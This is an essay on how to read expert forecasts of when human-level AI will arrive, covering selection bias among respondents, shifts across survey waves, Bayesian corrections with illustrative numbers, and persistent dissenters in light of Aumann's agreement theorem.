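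People may also enter the field because they expect AI to do good. Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. This gap may exist partly because enthusiasts become experts, but experts' greater knowledge of AI could also explain it. The question also didn't ask about timelines.

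One possible test is to compare people who joined the field at different times. If AI attracts more optimists during a boom, recent arrivals should give earlier dates than veterans. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of time in the field on forecasts of HLMI. But they compared four groups of only 36 to 65 people, and individual answers vary so much that the researchers could easily have missed a difference of several years.

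### A two-decade gap in older predictions

The best-known attempt to measure this selection effect, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, used public predictions that MIRI had collected. It sorted the predictors by occupation and worked out the first year in which each seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not. The medians below are for predictions made after 2000. The analysis is about a decade old, so they are useful for comparing groups but not as current forecasts.

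| Group | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|
| Futurists | 2031 |
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 2051 |
| Others | 2101 |

The median prediction from AGI researchers was 18 years earlier than the median from other AI researchers. The most optimistic members of the two groups differed by about five years, and the least optimistic by at least sixty. The samples were small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers and 6 from each of the remaining groups. The statements also spanned at least 12 years.

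AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so selection would produce such a gap. It also points out that this sorting biases the overall picture of opinion only if the optimistic groups state their views more often than their size warrants. About 80% of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded targeted AI or AGI researchers.

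AI Impacts admits that expertise could explain the gap just as well, since AGI researchers may have known more about the problem. Wishful thinking after they joined the field could also have contributed. A survey by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, suggested that computer scientists and other academics held similar views, which is some evidence against a large selection effect.

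Later forecasts give some support to the expertise explanation. According to Portfolio, the combined HLMI forecast in the AI Impacts surveys moved from 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in December 2024, which brought the wider field closer to the AGI researchers' old date. We would expect this if the AGI researchers had noticed something early, but excitement about new products could also have moved the field.

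AI Impacts also suggests that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gaps between the groups. The bias could still be larger if other differences between the groups partly offset it. For example, if AGI researchers' knowledge made their predicted dates ten years later while selection made them thirty years earlier, the gap would be only twenty years.

### Who answers a survey

AI Impacts took several steps to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they answered its 2023 survey. It wrote to every author it could reach from six publication venues and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". It also offered $50, after a pilot in which people offered money answered much more often. It received responses from 15% of the 18,459 working addresses. AI Impacts considers this normal, because an older analysis of online surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for a list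 that long.

Grace and colleagues then looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who hadn't.

| Group | How often its members answered | Difference in HLMI date |
|---|---|---|
| People working in industry | 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
| Women | 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents | None reported |
| Authors with at least 1,000 citations | 69% of the overall rate | Citations had no significant effect |
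| People in Asia | 84% of the overall rate | Respondents who took their first degree in Asia were 11 years earlier |

The last row allows a rough correction. About 39% of the respondents in the regional comparison had studied in Asia. If people who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, their true share was about 46%. Weighting their answers at 46% would make the combined date a little less than a year earlier.

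Opinions are harder to check than demographics. AI Impacts thinks that AI safety researchers, many of whom expect HLMI soon, are probably more likely to take part. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which gives a rough upper limit on the safety researchers' share. Even if all of these people gave earlier dates than everyone else, excluding them would move the median only to the current 55th percentile.

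Other researchers refuse because they dislike this kind of survey. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who had declined why they did so, and 12 answered. One worried that the research would help campaigns to slow AI down, and another that it would draw attention away from more systemic problems and towards long-term risks. Such people may well expect HLMI later than average. If they made up 10% of non-respondents, they would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all gave late dates, including them would also move the median to about the 55th percentile.

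With both corrections at their most extreme, the corrected median would fall at about the 59th percentile of the original answers. In the 2023 answers, the median time to a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years and the 85th percentile was 50 years, so the correction would probably add several years rather than several decades.

These checks can't rule out an unknown difference between the people who answered and the 85% who didn't. If half of the respondents expect HLMI by 2043, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Either extreme would require all the non-respondents to agree on whether HLMI will arrive by 2043, which is very hard to believe because they differ only moderately from the respondents in the ways Grace and colleagues could measure.

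The effect can be far larger when people take part because of the topic. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave AI a median 50% chance of causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave 5%. Selection explains only part of the gap, because the audience were not a sample of AI researchers and answered a slightly different question more than two years later. The question was also about risk rather than dates. Still, a reader should trust an open online poll about AI timelines much less than a survey that invites people from a fixed list.

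### Who speaks in public and who gains from a date

Interviews and essays come from people who want to speak publicly, and someone who expects HLMI in 2070 has less reason to seek an audience than someone who expects it in 2029. Public statements therefore probably lean early compared with the field as a whole. Survey organisers at least try to reach people who wouldn't volunteer their views.

Public resignations from AI laboratories probably also overrepresent people who expect AGI soon. *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reports that a researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI company, with a warning about the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. A colleague who concluded that AGI was far away might also leave, but would have little reason to announce why. Even if equal numbers left for each reason, the public would hear mostly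 from those who were alarmed.

It is less clear how departures change the mix of views among those who stay. After the resignation, the serving head of one of Anthropic's safety research teams said publicly that AI had more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within a decade, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. That implies at least a 10% chance of AI becoming that capable within the decade, so not everyone with early dates leaves.

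Joining an AI safety group selects more directly for early forecasts, because the work seems most urgent to people who think there is little time. The groups can also raise money more easily if donors share that belief. The summit attendees' median of 2033 is consistent with this selection, although they may also have studied the question more than most researchers.

Company leaders have the clearest financial reason to name an early date. A start-up founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said laboratories have to raise another $20 billion every year and depend on "managing investor expectations". He was explaining why laboratories would release their best models, but a chief executive under the same pressure also benefits from promising AGI soon.

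Insider.gr also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development. A need for investment explains this call less well than it explains a bold prediction, though the call may still persuade investors that the company's products are powerful.

Predicting a late date for AGI can also bring rewards. A professor whose methods compete with those of the large laboratories may gain standing by arguing that the laboratories' approach will fail. A company that wants to avoid regulation might prefer officials to think AGI is distant. These motives are plausible, but there is less evidence of them than of the pressure to raise money.

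### Why general researchers may be too late

Most published AI researchers haven't studied when HLMI will arrive, though they may seem neutral because most don't work on AGI or run companies. Only 7.6% of respondents in 2023 said they had given the question "a great deal" of thought. A researcher who has never considered it may fall back on a distant date because it sounds moderate.

Embarrassment could have the same effect. Field and colleagues note that AI has a reputation for failing to deliver on its promises. One laboratory researcher defended the term "singularity", an older name for runaway progress in AI, while acknowledging that people mock it. Two of the 25 interviewees, both academics, disliked the term "intelligence explosion". Academics who expect early dates may be especially likely to keep quiet or add a few years to their estimates.

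The 2023 survey contains an indirect test of this. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area had advanced towards human-level performance since they started working in it. These answers can be extrapolated without asking anyone to name a date for HLMI. For example, if an area covered 40% of the distance in 10 years, it would cover the rest in another 15 years at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years in the combined forecast for HLMI and 93 years for FAOL.

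The five-year difference for HLMI suggests that researchers did not push their dates back much out of embarrassment. Embarrassment may not explain any of the difference, because machines should reach human level in a typical research area before they can do every task. But the projections assume a constant pace, and 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Allowing for that would make the projections earlier and the difference larger. The much larger difference for FAOL probably comes more from the question's wording than from embarrassment.

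The survey compares people who had thought a lot about the question with those who had thought little, but only for risk, so it doesn't show whether researchers give earlier dates after thinking harder. The first group gave a median 9% chance of extinction or a similar disaster, and the second gave 5%. Grace and colleagues warn against reading too much into such differences, since thinking may improve a forecast, but people may also think more about AI because they are already worried.

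### Laboratory staff and academics in 2025

Field and colleagues compared laboratory staff and academics more directly in interviews in August and September 2025. The 25 participants included seven researchers at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine academics. The academics were more sceptical that AI systems would improve themselves at an explosive rate. The interviewers kept participants anonymous, so a wish to impress investors probably doesn't explain the difference.

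Selection could still explain the gap between the laboratory and university participants. The interviewers invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers, and others through papers and workshops on self-improving AI. Academics who study that subject probably take rapid progress more seriously than most academics, so the gap between laboratories and universities in general may be wider than the interviews suggest.

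Laboratory staff may also know more than outsiders. Of the 25 participants, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for their own use. If that happens, outsiders could begin to predict dates that are too late, even without any selection effect.

On the LEAP panel, by contrast, forecasts differed little by profession. The two results are compatible, because everyone on LEAP agreed to answer questions about AI every month, and this shared interest may matter more than a person's job. Field and colleagues also asked about explosive growth, a more divisive subject than most of those in LEAP's questions.

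Disagreement within organisations is another reason not to treat group membership as decisive. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, people with similar training who work in the same organisation and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

### Comparing groups with opposite biases

If selection makes one group's median too early and another's too late, the median of an unselected group with the same knowledge should lie between them. For example, if the summit attendees' 2033 is too early and the LEAP experts' 2050 is too late, the unselected median would fall within that 17-year range, ignoring the differences between the two groups' milestones.

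The range is valid only if the biases are opposite. If optimism also drew the LEAP experts into their fields, both medians could be too early. Even a valid range bounds only the estimate that a group without the bias would give, and that group could still be wrong about when HLMI will arrive.

Superforecasters make a better comparison group because their views on AI had little to do with their selection. Their median date on LEAP's AGI question was only three years earlier than the experts'. If selection had made the experts' dates decades too early, we would expect the superforecasters' median to be much later.

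This is fairly good evidence against a large bias towards early dates on that panel, but it doesn't exclude one. Superforecasters may rely on what AI experts say and so inherit the experts' bias. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, whose choice of profession may have had nothing to do with optimism about AI, so the comparison shows little about lab staff or safety researchers.

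### Including the filter in the likelihoods

A reader who can estimate the strength of a filter should include it in the likelihoods. The following example uses invented numbers for the earlier field in which optimists are overrepresented. If HLMI arrives by the end of 2046, 80% of optimists and 50% of other researchers expect it by then. If it arrives later or never, 60% of optimists and 30% of others still expect it by that date.

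Now suppose a survey finds that 57% of the field expect HLMI by the end of 2046. For each strength of the filter, the reader works out the expected share under each hypothesis and compares it with 57%. To calculate the likelihoods, the reader assumes that survey results are normally distributed around the expected share, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The prior for arrival by 2046 is 55%, as in the running example.

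| Optimists' rate of entry compared with others | Expected share if HLMI arrives by 2046 | Expected share if later or never | Likelihood ratio | Posterior for arrival by 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 59% | 39% | 5.0 | 86% |
| 3 times as high | 67% | 47% | 1.0 | 56% |
| 6 times as high | 72% | 52% | 0.4 | 33% |

Without a filter, 57% is close to the share the reader would expect if HLMI arrived by 2046, so the survey is strong evidence that it will. If optimists enter three times as often, 57% is halfway between the shares expected with and without arrival by 2046, so the survey is almost no evidence either way. If they enter six times as often, 57% is below the share expected with arrival by 2046, so the survey is evidence against it.

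A reader who doesn't know how strong the filter is can average the likelihoods over the possibilities. If the three rows are equally plausible, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2 and the posterior is 59%. The survey is then weak evidence, though it would be strong evidence if the reader knew there was no filter.

The same uncertainty can widen a forecast expressed as a date. Suppose the average of a group's dates has a typical error of 11 years before any correction for selection. If the reader thinks selection has made the dates too early by 0 to 20 years, with every value equally likely, the best estimate should move 10 years later. This correction has a typical error of about 6 years. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total typical error rises to about 12 years.

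If the reader doesn't know the direction of the bias, which could make the estimate anything from 20 years too early to 20 years too late, they have no reason to move it. But the estimate's typical error should rise from 11 years to about 16.

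## Reading shifts in opinion over time

A bias that stays the same from one survey to the next does not affect the change between them. If selection makes a panel's dates 15 years too early in both surveys, the shift between them is still about right. A shift can therefore be informative even when a single survey is hard to interpret, provided that the people surveyed, the question and the analysis stayed the same.

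### Four records of changing forecasts

AI Impacts has the longest record. The table gives the combined forecasts from its four waves. Most of the figures for the first three waves come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the last come from Portfolio.

| When researchers answered | 50% chance of HLMI | Years away | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 |
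| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

Forecasts for the two milestones sometimes moved in opposite directions. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI forecast moved one year earlier and the FAOL forecast moved 28 years later. Forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, also moved both ways. Of the 18 task forecasts in the 2016 survey, 15 have since moved later and 3 earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11. The average change was one year, compared with 13 years for HLMI, partly because researchers already expected most of the tasks within a decade.

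LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, and its eighth, in April and May 2026, included the same question about how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

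On Metaculus, the median forecast for AGI was 50 years away in 2020. By December 2024 it was 2031, as 80,000 Hours reports.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project have moved their timelines both later and earlier. Their AI 2027 project gave superhuman coders about a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, but in January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by then. In November 2026 he wrote that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). These are three different milestones, so the size of his shift is unclear, but "after all" suggests that he had stopped expecting an intelligence explosion in 2027 and then changed his mind.

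### Changes in the sample, the question or the analysis

The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and most of that shift seems to reflect a real change in opinion. The organisers widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but authors from the old and new venues held similar opinions. The shift was also statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. Even respondents given the fixed-years format, which produces later dates, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, closer than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

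The five-year fall between 2023 and December 2024 is less certain because the response rate dropped from 15% to 10%. But a change in where respondents came from probably can't explain the fall. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave dates 11 years earlier than other respondents, so their share of the sample would have had to rise by about 45 percentage points to move the average by five years.

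Small changes mean little, because two sources can differ by as much on the same wave. Portfolio gives 2059 for the 2022 wave and Grace and colleagues give 2060, and that one-year difference is as large as the whole change between 2016 and 2022. Comparisons should also use results that analysts obtained in the same way. Comparing the 2073 that Adamczewski calculated from the 2023 answers with the 2042 from the next wave would show a 31-year shift, but most of it would come from his merging of HLMI with FAOL.

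LEAP avoids changes in the sample by comparing forecasts from the same 264 experts and superforecasters. The averages went up, but only slightly more people raised their forecasts by more than one level (15%) than lowered them by more than one level (11%). The other 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The repeated question is about AI's importance in 2040, so it gives only indirect evidence about dates for HLMI.

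Anyone can join Metaculus at any time, so its median forecast can shift because the participants have changed. If 100 participants expect AGI in 2050, and 150 newcomers who expect it in 2032 join after a famous product launch, the median falls by 18 years even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Why "always twenty years away" can be reasonable

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) remarks that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when they are made. A sensible forecaster could give the same answer every year, so this pattern does not prove that forecasters are not thinking, although people often cite it as proof.

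Suppose that HLMI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it has still not arrived after n years is:

0.965^n

The probability that HLMI has not yet arrived falls to one half after about 19.5 years, so the median wait is about 20 years. If a year passes without HLMI, the calculation starts again with the same numbers, and the median wait is still about 20 years. There is a 70% chance that HLMI will not arrive in the next ten years, and if it doesn't, the forecaster will still give a median wait of about 20 years.

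She does learn something each year. At the start, her probability that HLMI arrives within 20 years is 51.0%. After one year without it, her probability for the same deadline is 49.2%. The small fall balances the 3.5% chance that HLMI would have arrived and raised her probability to 100%:

0.035 × 100% + 0.965 × 49.2% = 51.0%

A constant yearly chance of arrival makes sense for a technology that depends on a discovery nobody can foresee, but less sense for one that researchers approach by measurable steps.

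The saying also describes the surveys poorly. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% of 123 participants at a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Müller and Bostrom's own survey of 2012–13 gave a median of 2040 for machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. In the AI Impacts series, the forecast wait shrank from 45 years to 18. If the chance were the same every year within each forecast, the annual chance would have risen from about 1.5% to 3.8%.

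The constant-chance model also gives a better baseline for judging a shift in opinion. Under this model, forecasters whose view hadn't changed would still have thought HLMI was 45 years away in 2022, and would have named 2067. They named 2060, so their estimate of the time remaining had fallen by about seven years, although the date they named had moved by only one.

### What a coherent forecaster can predict about her own views

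The rule that possible posteriors must average to the prior also applies to a forecaster's own future views. If she expects her future probability to be higher on average, she already has a reason to raise it now, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in a 2023 essay on the risk of an AI catastrophe.

A person can sometimes predict which way her opinion will change, though people often assume she can't. Carlsmith gives the case of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her confidence is about to rise. But it would rise by only one point, and there is a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points.

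Shifts in a median date can be even more predictable. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a 45% chance that HLMI arrives in 2035 and a 55% chance that it arrives in 2065, so her median is 2065. A research result due next year has an 80% chance of raising her probability for 2035 to 55% and a 20% chance of cutting it to 5%. Weighted by their chances, these two probabilities average 45%, as the rule requires, but she can be 80% sure that her median will move 30 years earlier, to 2035. Her average date would move three years earlier in the first case and twelve years later in the second, so its expected change is zero.

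Carlsmith also says that the chance of a probability ever growing to x times its present size should be at most 1 in x. Someone who gives the early hypothesis 20% should therefore see at most a 50% chance of ever giving it 40%, and at most a 25% chance of ever giving it 80%.

Some people with settled views should still expect to become more worried. Carlsmith, borrowing from Katja Grace, describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. If there is a waterfall, it has a 10% chance of being large enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile downstream saying so. The passengers will probably find no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. The missing sign can explain that two-point rise, but not a rise to 50%.

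### Surprises or slow learning

The forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row. If each shift had been equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction one time in four, so the run alone is weak evidence that researchers are slow to learn. The shifts could also reflect a series of real surprises.

According to Carlsmith, people learn slowly because they accept a forecast in the abstract but react to it only when they see what it predicted. In his example, someone is 80% sure that a coming model will be frighteningly capable. If it is, she will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if not, at 10%. Her probability should already be 42%. If she says 10% because the model still feels remote, her later alarm is an avoidable mistake. The same could happen with timelines if researchers expect an advance but move their dates earlier only after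 trying the product.

Carlsmith says he has made this mistake himself. In 2021 he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. He thinks the earlier number may simply have been wrong, and that it is better to say "oops" than to keep an estimate just to be consistent.

Some survey answers seem to lag behind AI progress. In 2022 researchers expected AI to be able to write simple Python code around 2027, and in 2023 they changed this to 2025. 80,000 Hours thinks AI could perhaps already do it in 2023. Answers like this complicate the finding that forecasts for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later since 2016. The survey asks how far in the future a task lies, so respondents who don't realise that AI can already do it will name a later year in each new survey.

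A recent example of surprise comes from the eighth wave of LEAP, in which experts predicted the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR, the non-profit that runs the test, published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes, so more than four fifths of the predicted growth had appeared in under three weeks. One fast result does not prove that the experts learn slowly, but if they keep underestimating progress, slow learning becomes the better explanation.

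### Whether to extrapolate the drift

A reader can anticipate the next shift in expert opinion by extrapolating only if the experts are slow to take in new evidence. If they take it all in as it arrives, the next surprise could move their forecasts in either direction. 80,000 Hours anticipated a shift in a small way when it said, in a review with figures from January 2025, that the researchers surveyed in 2023 would probably give earlier dates by 2025. The forecast in the fourth wave was five years earlier.

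Predicting the direction in which expert forecasts will shift is much easier than predicting how far they will shift. The simplest method draws a line through the forecasts from two surveys and extends it to the date when researchers would expect HLMI immediately.

| Surveys compared | Movement of the HLMI date | Year in which the line meets the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 and 2022 | 1 year in 6 years | About 2055 |
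| 2022 and 2023 | 13 years in 15 months | Late 2025 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 5 years in 14 months | 2028 |

These results come from the same series but differ by almost 30 years. One has already proved wrong, since HLMI did not arrive in 2025.

The correction is smaller if researchers have been slowly absorbing one large piece of news that reached them after the 2022 survey, with each shift in their forecasts smaller than the last. The shifts so far are 13 years and 5 years. If each later shift is also 5/13 of the one before, the remaining shifts add up to about 3 years, and the date settles near 2039. Two shifts are too few to establish such a pattern, so 3 years is only a rough estimate of the lag.

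Adjusting an old survey for known events is safer than extending the trend in forecasts. A reader can ask how the researchers who answered in December 2024 would have changed their forecasts after seeing the AI systems of the following two years. This method uses evidence about AI itself, and the adjusted date would be later if those systems had disappointed.

### When one event moves everyone

Several of these shifts span OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2022 survey closed that August, and the next one opened in October 2023. Samotsvety, the forecasting team, also moved its AGI forecast considerably earlier between 2022 and 2023, and the Metaculus figures are from 2020 and 2024. Three groups' responses to the same product are not independent pieces of evidence. A reader who had already shortened their own timeline because of ChatGPT would count it twice by also adding the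 experts' reactions.

A clearer case began on 5 November 2026, when METR published a report on Anthropic, where four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks. According to Mother Jones, the report concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping with the work. Within weeks, Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra had all issued alarming warnings about the near future. In 2022, forum users had named all three among the people they deferred to most. The three also belong to a small circle. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano.

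In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the new forecasts but thinks many forecasters seem to be "fixing their failure to update previously". He asks why anyone needed METR's visit to believe what the companies had been saying about their own pace. He also worries that some people are now overcorrecting. He puts the chance that AI able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%, lower than the AI Futures Project does.

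Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader studies the METR report and judges its findings twice as probable under the early hypothesis as under the late one. The odds of early to late become 8 to 9. The reader then hears that ten forecasters have shortened their timelines. Treating each forecaster as separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 would multiply the odds by almost 58, making the early hypothesis about 51 times as probable as the late one. But forecasters who had read the same report would probably have shortened their timelines under either hypothesis. A ratio of 1.2 for the whole group might be fair, which leaves the odds close to even.

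The ratio should be above 1 if the forecasters understand the report better than the reader does, or know something it leaves out. Anthropic redacted the most important data, so METR's visiting researchers may have seen evidence that forecasters who know only the published version could not.

It can be hard to show that one event caused a shift. When the METR report came out, for example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) could also cite Anthropic's statement that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 90% of the code being added to Anthropic's codebase. The best clues are the dates when people changed their forecasts and the reasons they gave. A forecaster who moved in September because of her own experiments adds more evidence than one who moved on 6 November.

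### What early and late arrival predict

If HLMI arrives in 2030, researchers who thought in December 2024 that it was 18 years away must either shorten their estimate of the remaining wait by more than three years per year or be caught by surprise. If it arrives in 2060, their predicted date of 2042 must at some point stop moving earlier and move 18 years later. Further rapid shortening is therefore more likely if HLMI arrives in 2030, and a reversal is more likely if it arrives in 2060. But a reversal could take a decade to begin, so another shift to an earlier date would be only weak evidence against arrival in 2060.

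How widely a shift in opinion spreads helps to distinguish real progress from passing enthusiasm. If HLMI is a few years away, shorter timelines should spread beyond AI safety circles to sceptical academics and superforecasters, and machines should start to complete specific tasks earlier than forecast. If HLMI is far away, excitement about a product could still shorten the timelines of people who follow AI closely, but other groups would have less reason to shorten theirs, and machines would complete specific tasks later than forecast. The LEAP results are slight evidence of a broad shift, because the superforecasters started with lower estimates than the experts and raised them about twice as much.

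A reader can learn more from a shift in opinion than from a single survey when most of the error persists from one survey to the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a panel's lasting bias is typically 15 years and that each survey adds a fresh error of typically 3 years. A single survey's date is then typically off by about 15 years, while the change between two surveys is typically off by only about 4. If the fresh errors were as large as the lasting bias, the change would be no more accurate than a single survey's date.

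How much the reader's own timeline moves still depends on what caused the shift. In the table, two readers start from the running example's priors and see the same broad move towards earlier dates. All the likelihoods are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood if the cause is new to the reader | Posterior | Likelihood if the reader has already counted the cause | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
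| Early | 20% | 0.60 | 31% | 0.60 | 21% |
| Middle | 35% | 0.45 | 40% | 0.58 | 36% |
| Late | 45% | 0.25 | 29% | 0.55 | 43% |

The first reader, who has not followed AI, learns from the shift that something important has happened. The second already knows what happened and raises their estimate by one percentage point, because the experts may have understood it better.

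## Interpreting experts who never change their minds

The average forecast has moved by decades, but some well-known experts have defended much the same view throughout. A persistent dissenter is someone who keeps a minority view for years despite knowing the majority's view and arguments. Some persistent dissenters on AI timelines expected human-level AI to arrive early when hardly anyone else did. Others still reject early dates, or the methods of the leading companies, after years of rapid progress.

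Experts who never change their minds may have noticed something the majority missed, or they may be unable to revise their views. Their opinions deserve much more weight in the first case.

### Who has really held still

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec expected AI to match human intelligence around 2010. He changed his forecast in his 1999 book *Robot*, where he expected machines to reason as well as people by about 2040. Part of the 30-year difference is because the earlier date was for a supercomputer and the later one was for robots.

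The inventor Ray Kurzweil has changed his forecast less. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, also from 1999, he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He kept that date in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in late 2025 that he had publicly held the same prediction since 2009, a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

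Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, maintains that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of system. But he disagrees mainly about how to reach human-level AI rather than when. In 2024 he wrote that it would take several years, if not a decade, and might take much longer.

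Gary Marcus argued in a 2022 essay that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, was hitting a wall. That year he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by 2029, and he still denies that it has arrived.

This evidence isn't enough to record either man as a supporter of the late hypothesis, because someone can reject a popular method for years without predicting an unusual date for HLMI. A decade from 2024 is 2034, which falls under the middle hypothesis, and Marcus could win his bet even if HLMI arrived in 2032.

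### A fixed date can hide a change of mind

A forecaster who names the same year for a long time has usually changed their beliefs a good deal. In 2009, Legg's median date for AGI, 2028, was 19 years away. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, a median wait of 19 years implies a chance of about 3.6% a year. By the end of 2025 only three years were left, and a 50% chance within three years requires about 21% a year. If Legg had kept the yearly chance at 3.6%, his median would have moved to 2044 by then.

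A forecaster who had always expected the yearly chance of AGI to rise would need less new evidence to keep the same date. They would still need some, because each year without AGI rules out some of the ways it could have arrived before 2028. The date alone doesn't show whether Legg took the progress of those years as a sign that AGI was on schedule or kept the date out of habit.

Under the constant-chance model, a sceptic who says "twenty years" in every interview may not have changed their view. A record of a persistent dissenter should therefore include the date they name and how far away it was at the time.

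### Aumann's theorem

A theorem from Aumann (1976), *Agreeing to Disagree*, makes lasting disagreement puzzling. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people base them on quite different information. Two people have common knowledge of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

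This example, with invented numbers, shows how two people can come to agree without discussing their evidence. Anna and Ben both start out giving HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2046. Each then privately sees one research result that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and their results are independent.

1. Anna's result points to arrival by 2046, so she moves to 70%. Ben's points to later arrival, so he moves to 30%. They announce these numbers at the same moment.
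2. Anna knows that Ben started at 50%, so she can work out from his 30% which way his result pointed. Ben can do the same with her 70%.
3. The two results are equally strong and cancel out, so both return to 50%.

If Anna still said 70% after hearing Ben's estimate of 30%, Ben would have to conclude that she did not think his estimate was based on evidence as good as hers.

The proof relies on averages. Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's posterior is 70%. Then her private evidence must leave her at 70% in every situation compatible with her and Ben's common knowledge, or her posterior would not be common knowledge. The average probability across these situations, calculated from the shared prior, must also be 70%. If it were also common knowledge that Ben's posterior is 30%, the same reasoning would make the average 30%. Both calculations use the same prior and the same situations,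 so they cannot give different answers.

Forecasters can have equal posteriors without having used all the evidence they hold between them. In the earlier example of four equally likely situations, both forecasters say 50%, although together they know enough to say 90%. Their agreement satisfies the theorem, but neither can learn anything from the other's number.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that the theorem is so strong because another person's opinion summarizes everything that person knows. Learning that opinion can be enough to remove any disagreement that comes from having different information.

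### Which assumption fails

Leading AI researchers have known for years roughly what the others think, and they still disagree, so at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail. The researchers may have different priors, or they may lack common knowledge that they all reason rationally by Bayes' rule. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes the assumption of identical priors as especially doubtful in practice. It adds that people may also struggle to make their honest probabilities common knowledge. This is a real worry when a public figure has a company to finance or a reputation to protect.

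Private information can't explain an open disagreement by itself, as the economist Philip Trammell illustrates with a weather forecast. In the case of AI, suppose a laboratory employee has just tested an unreleased model, and a friend knows about the test but not the result. Their probabilities now differ, and the friend can't correct hers because she doesn't know whether to raise or lower it. Once the employee tells her "mine is higher than yours", she knows to raise hers. If the friend still won't raise it, she must doubt the employee's prior or reasoning.

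Trammell thinks people make two opposite mistakes about these disagreements. One is to attribute them entirely to differences in information and side with whoever has studied the subject more. For example, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Mark Zuckerberg disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's supporters sometimes dismiss Zuckerberg because he has spent far less time on the arguments. But if Zuckerberg thought Yudkowsky was simply better informed, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view on hearing it, without reading anything. His refusal is evidence that something else is wrong with that view. The more expert Yudkowsky is, the more Zuckerberg's refusal also counts, because he is rejecting a better source.

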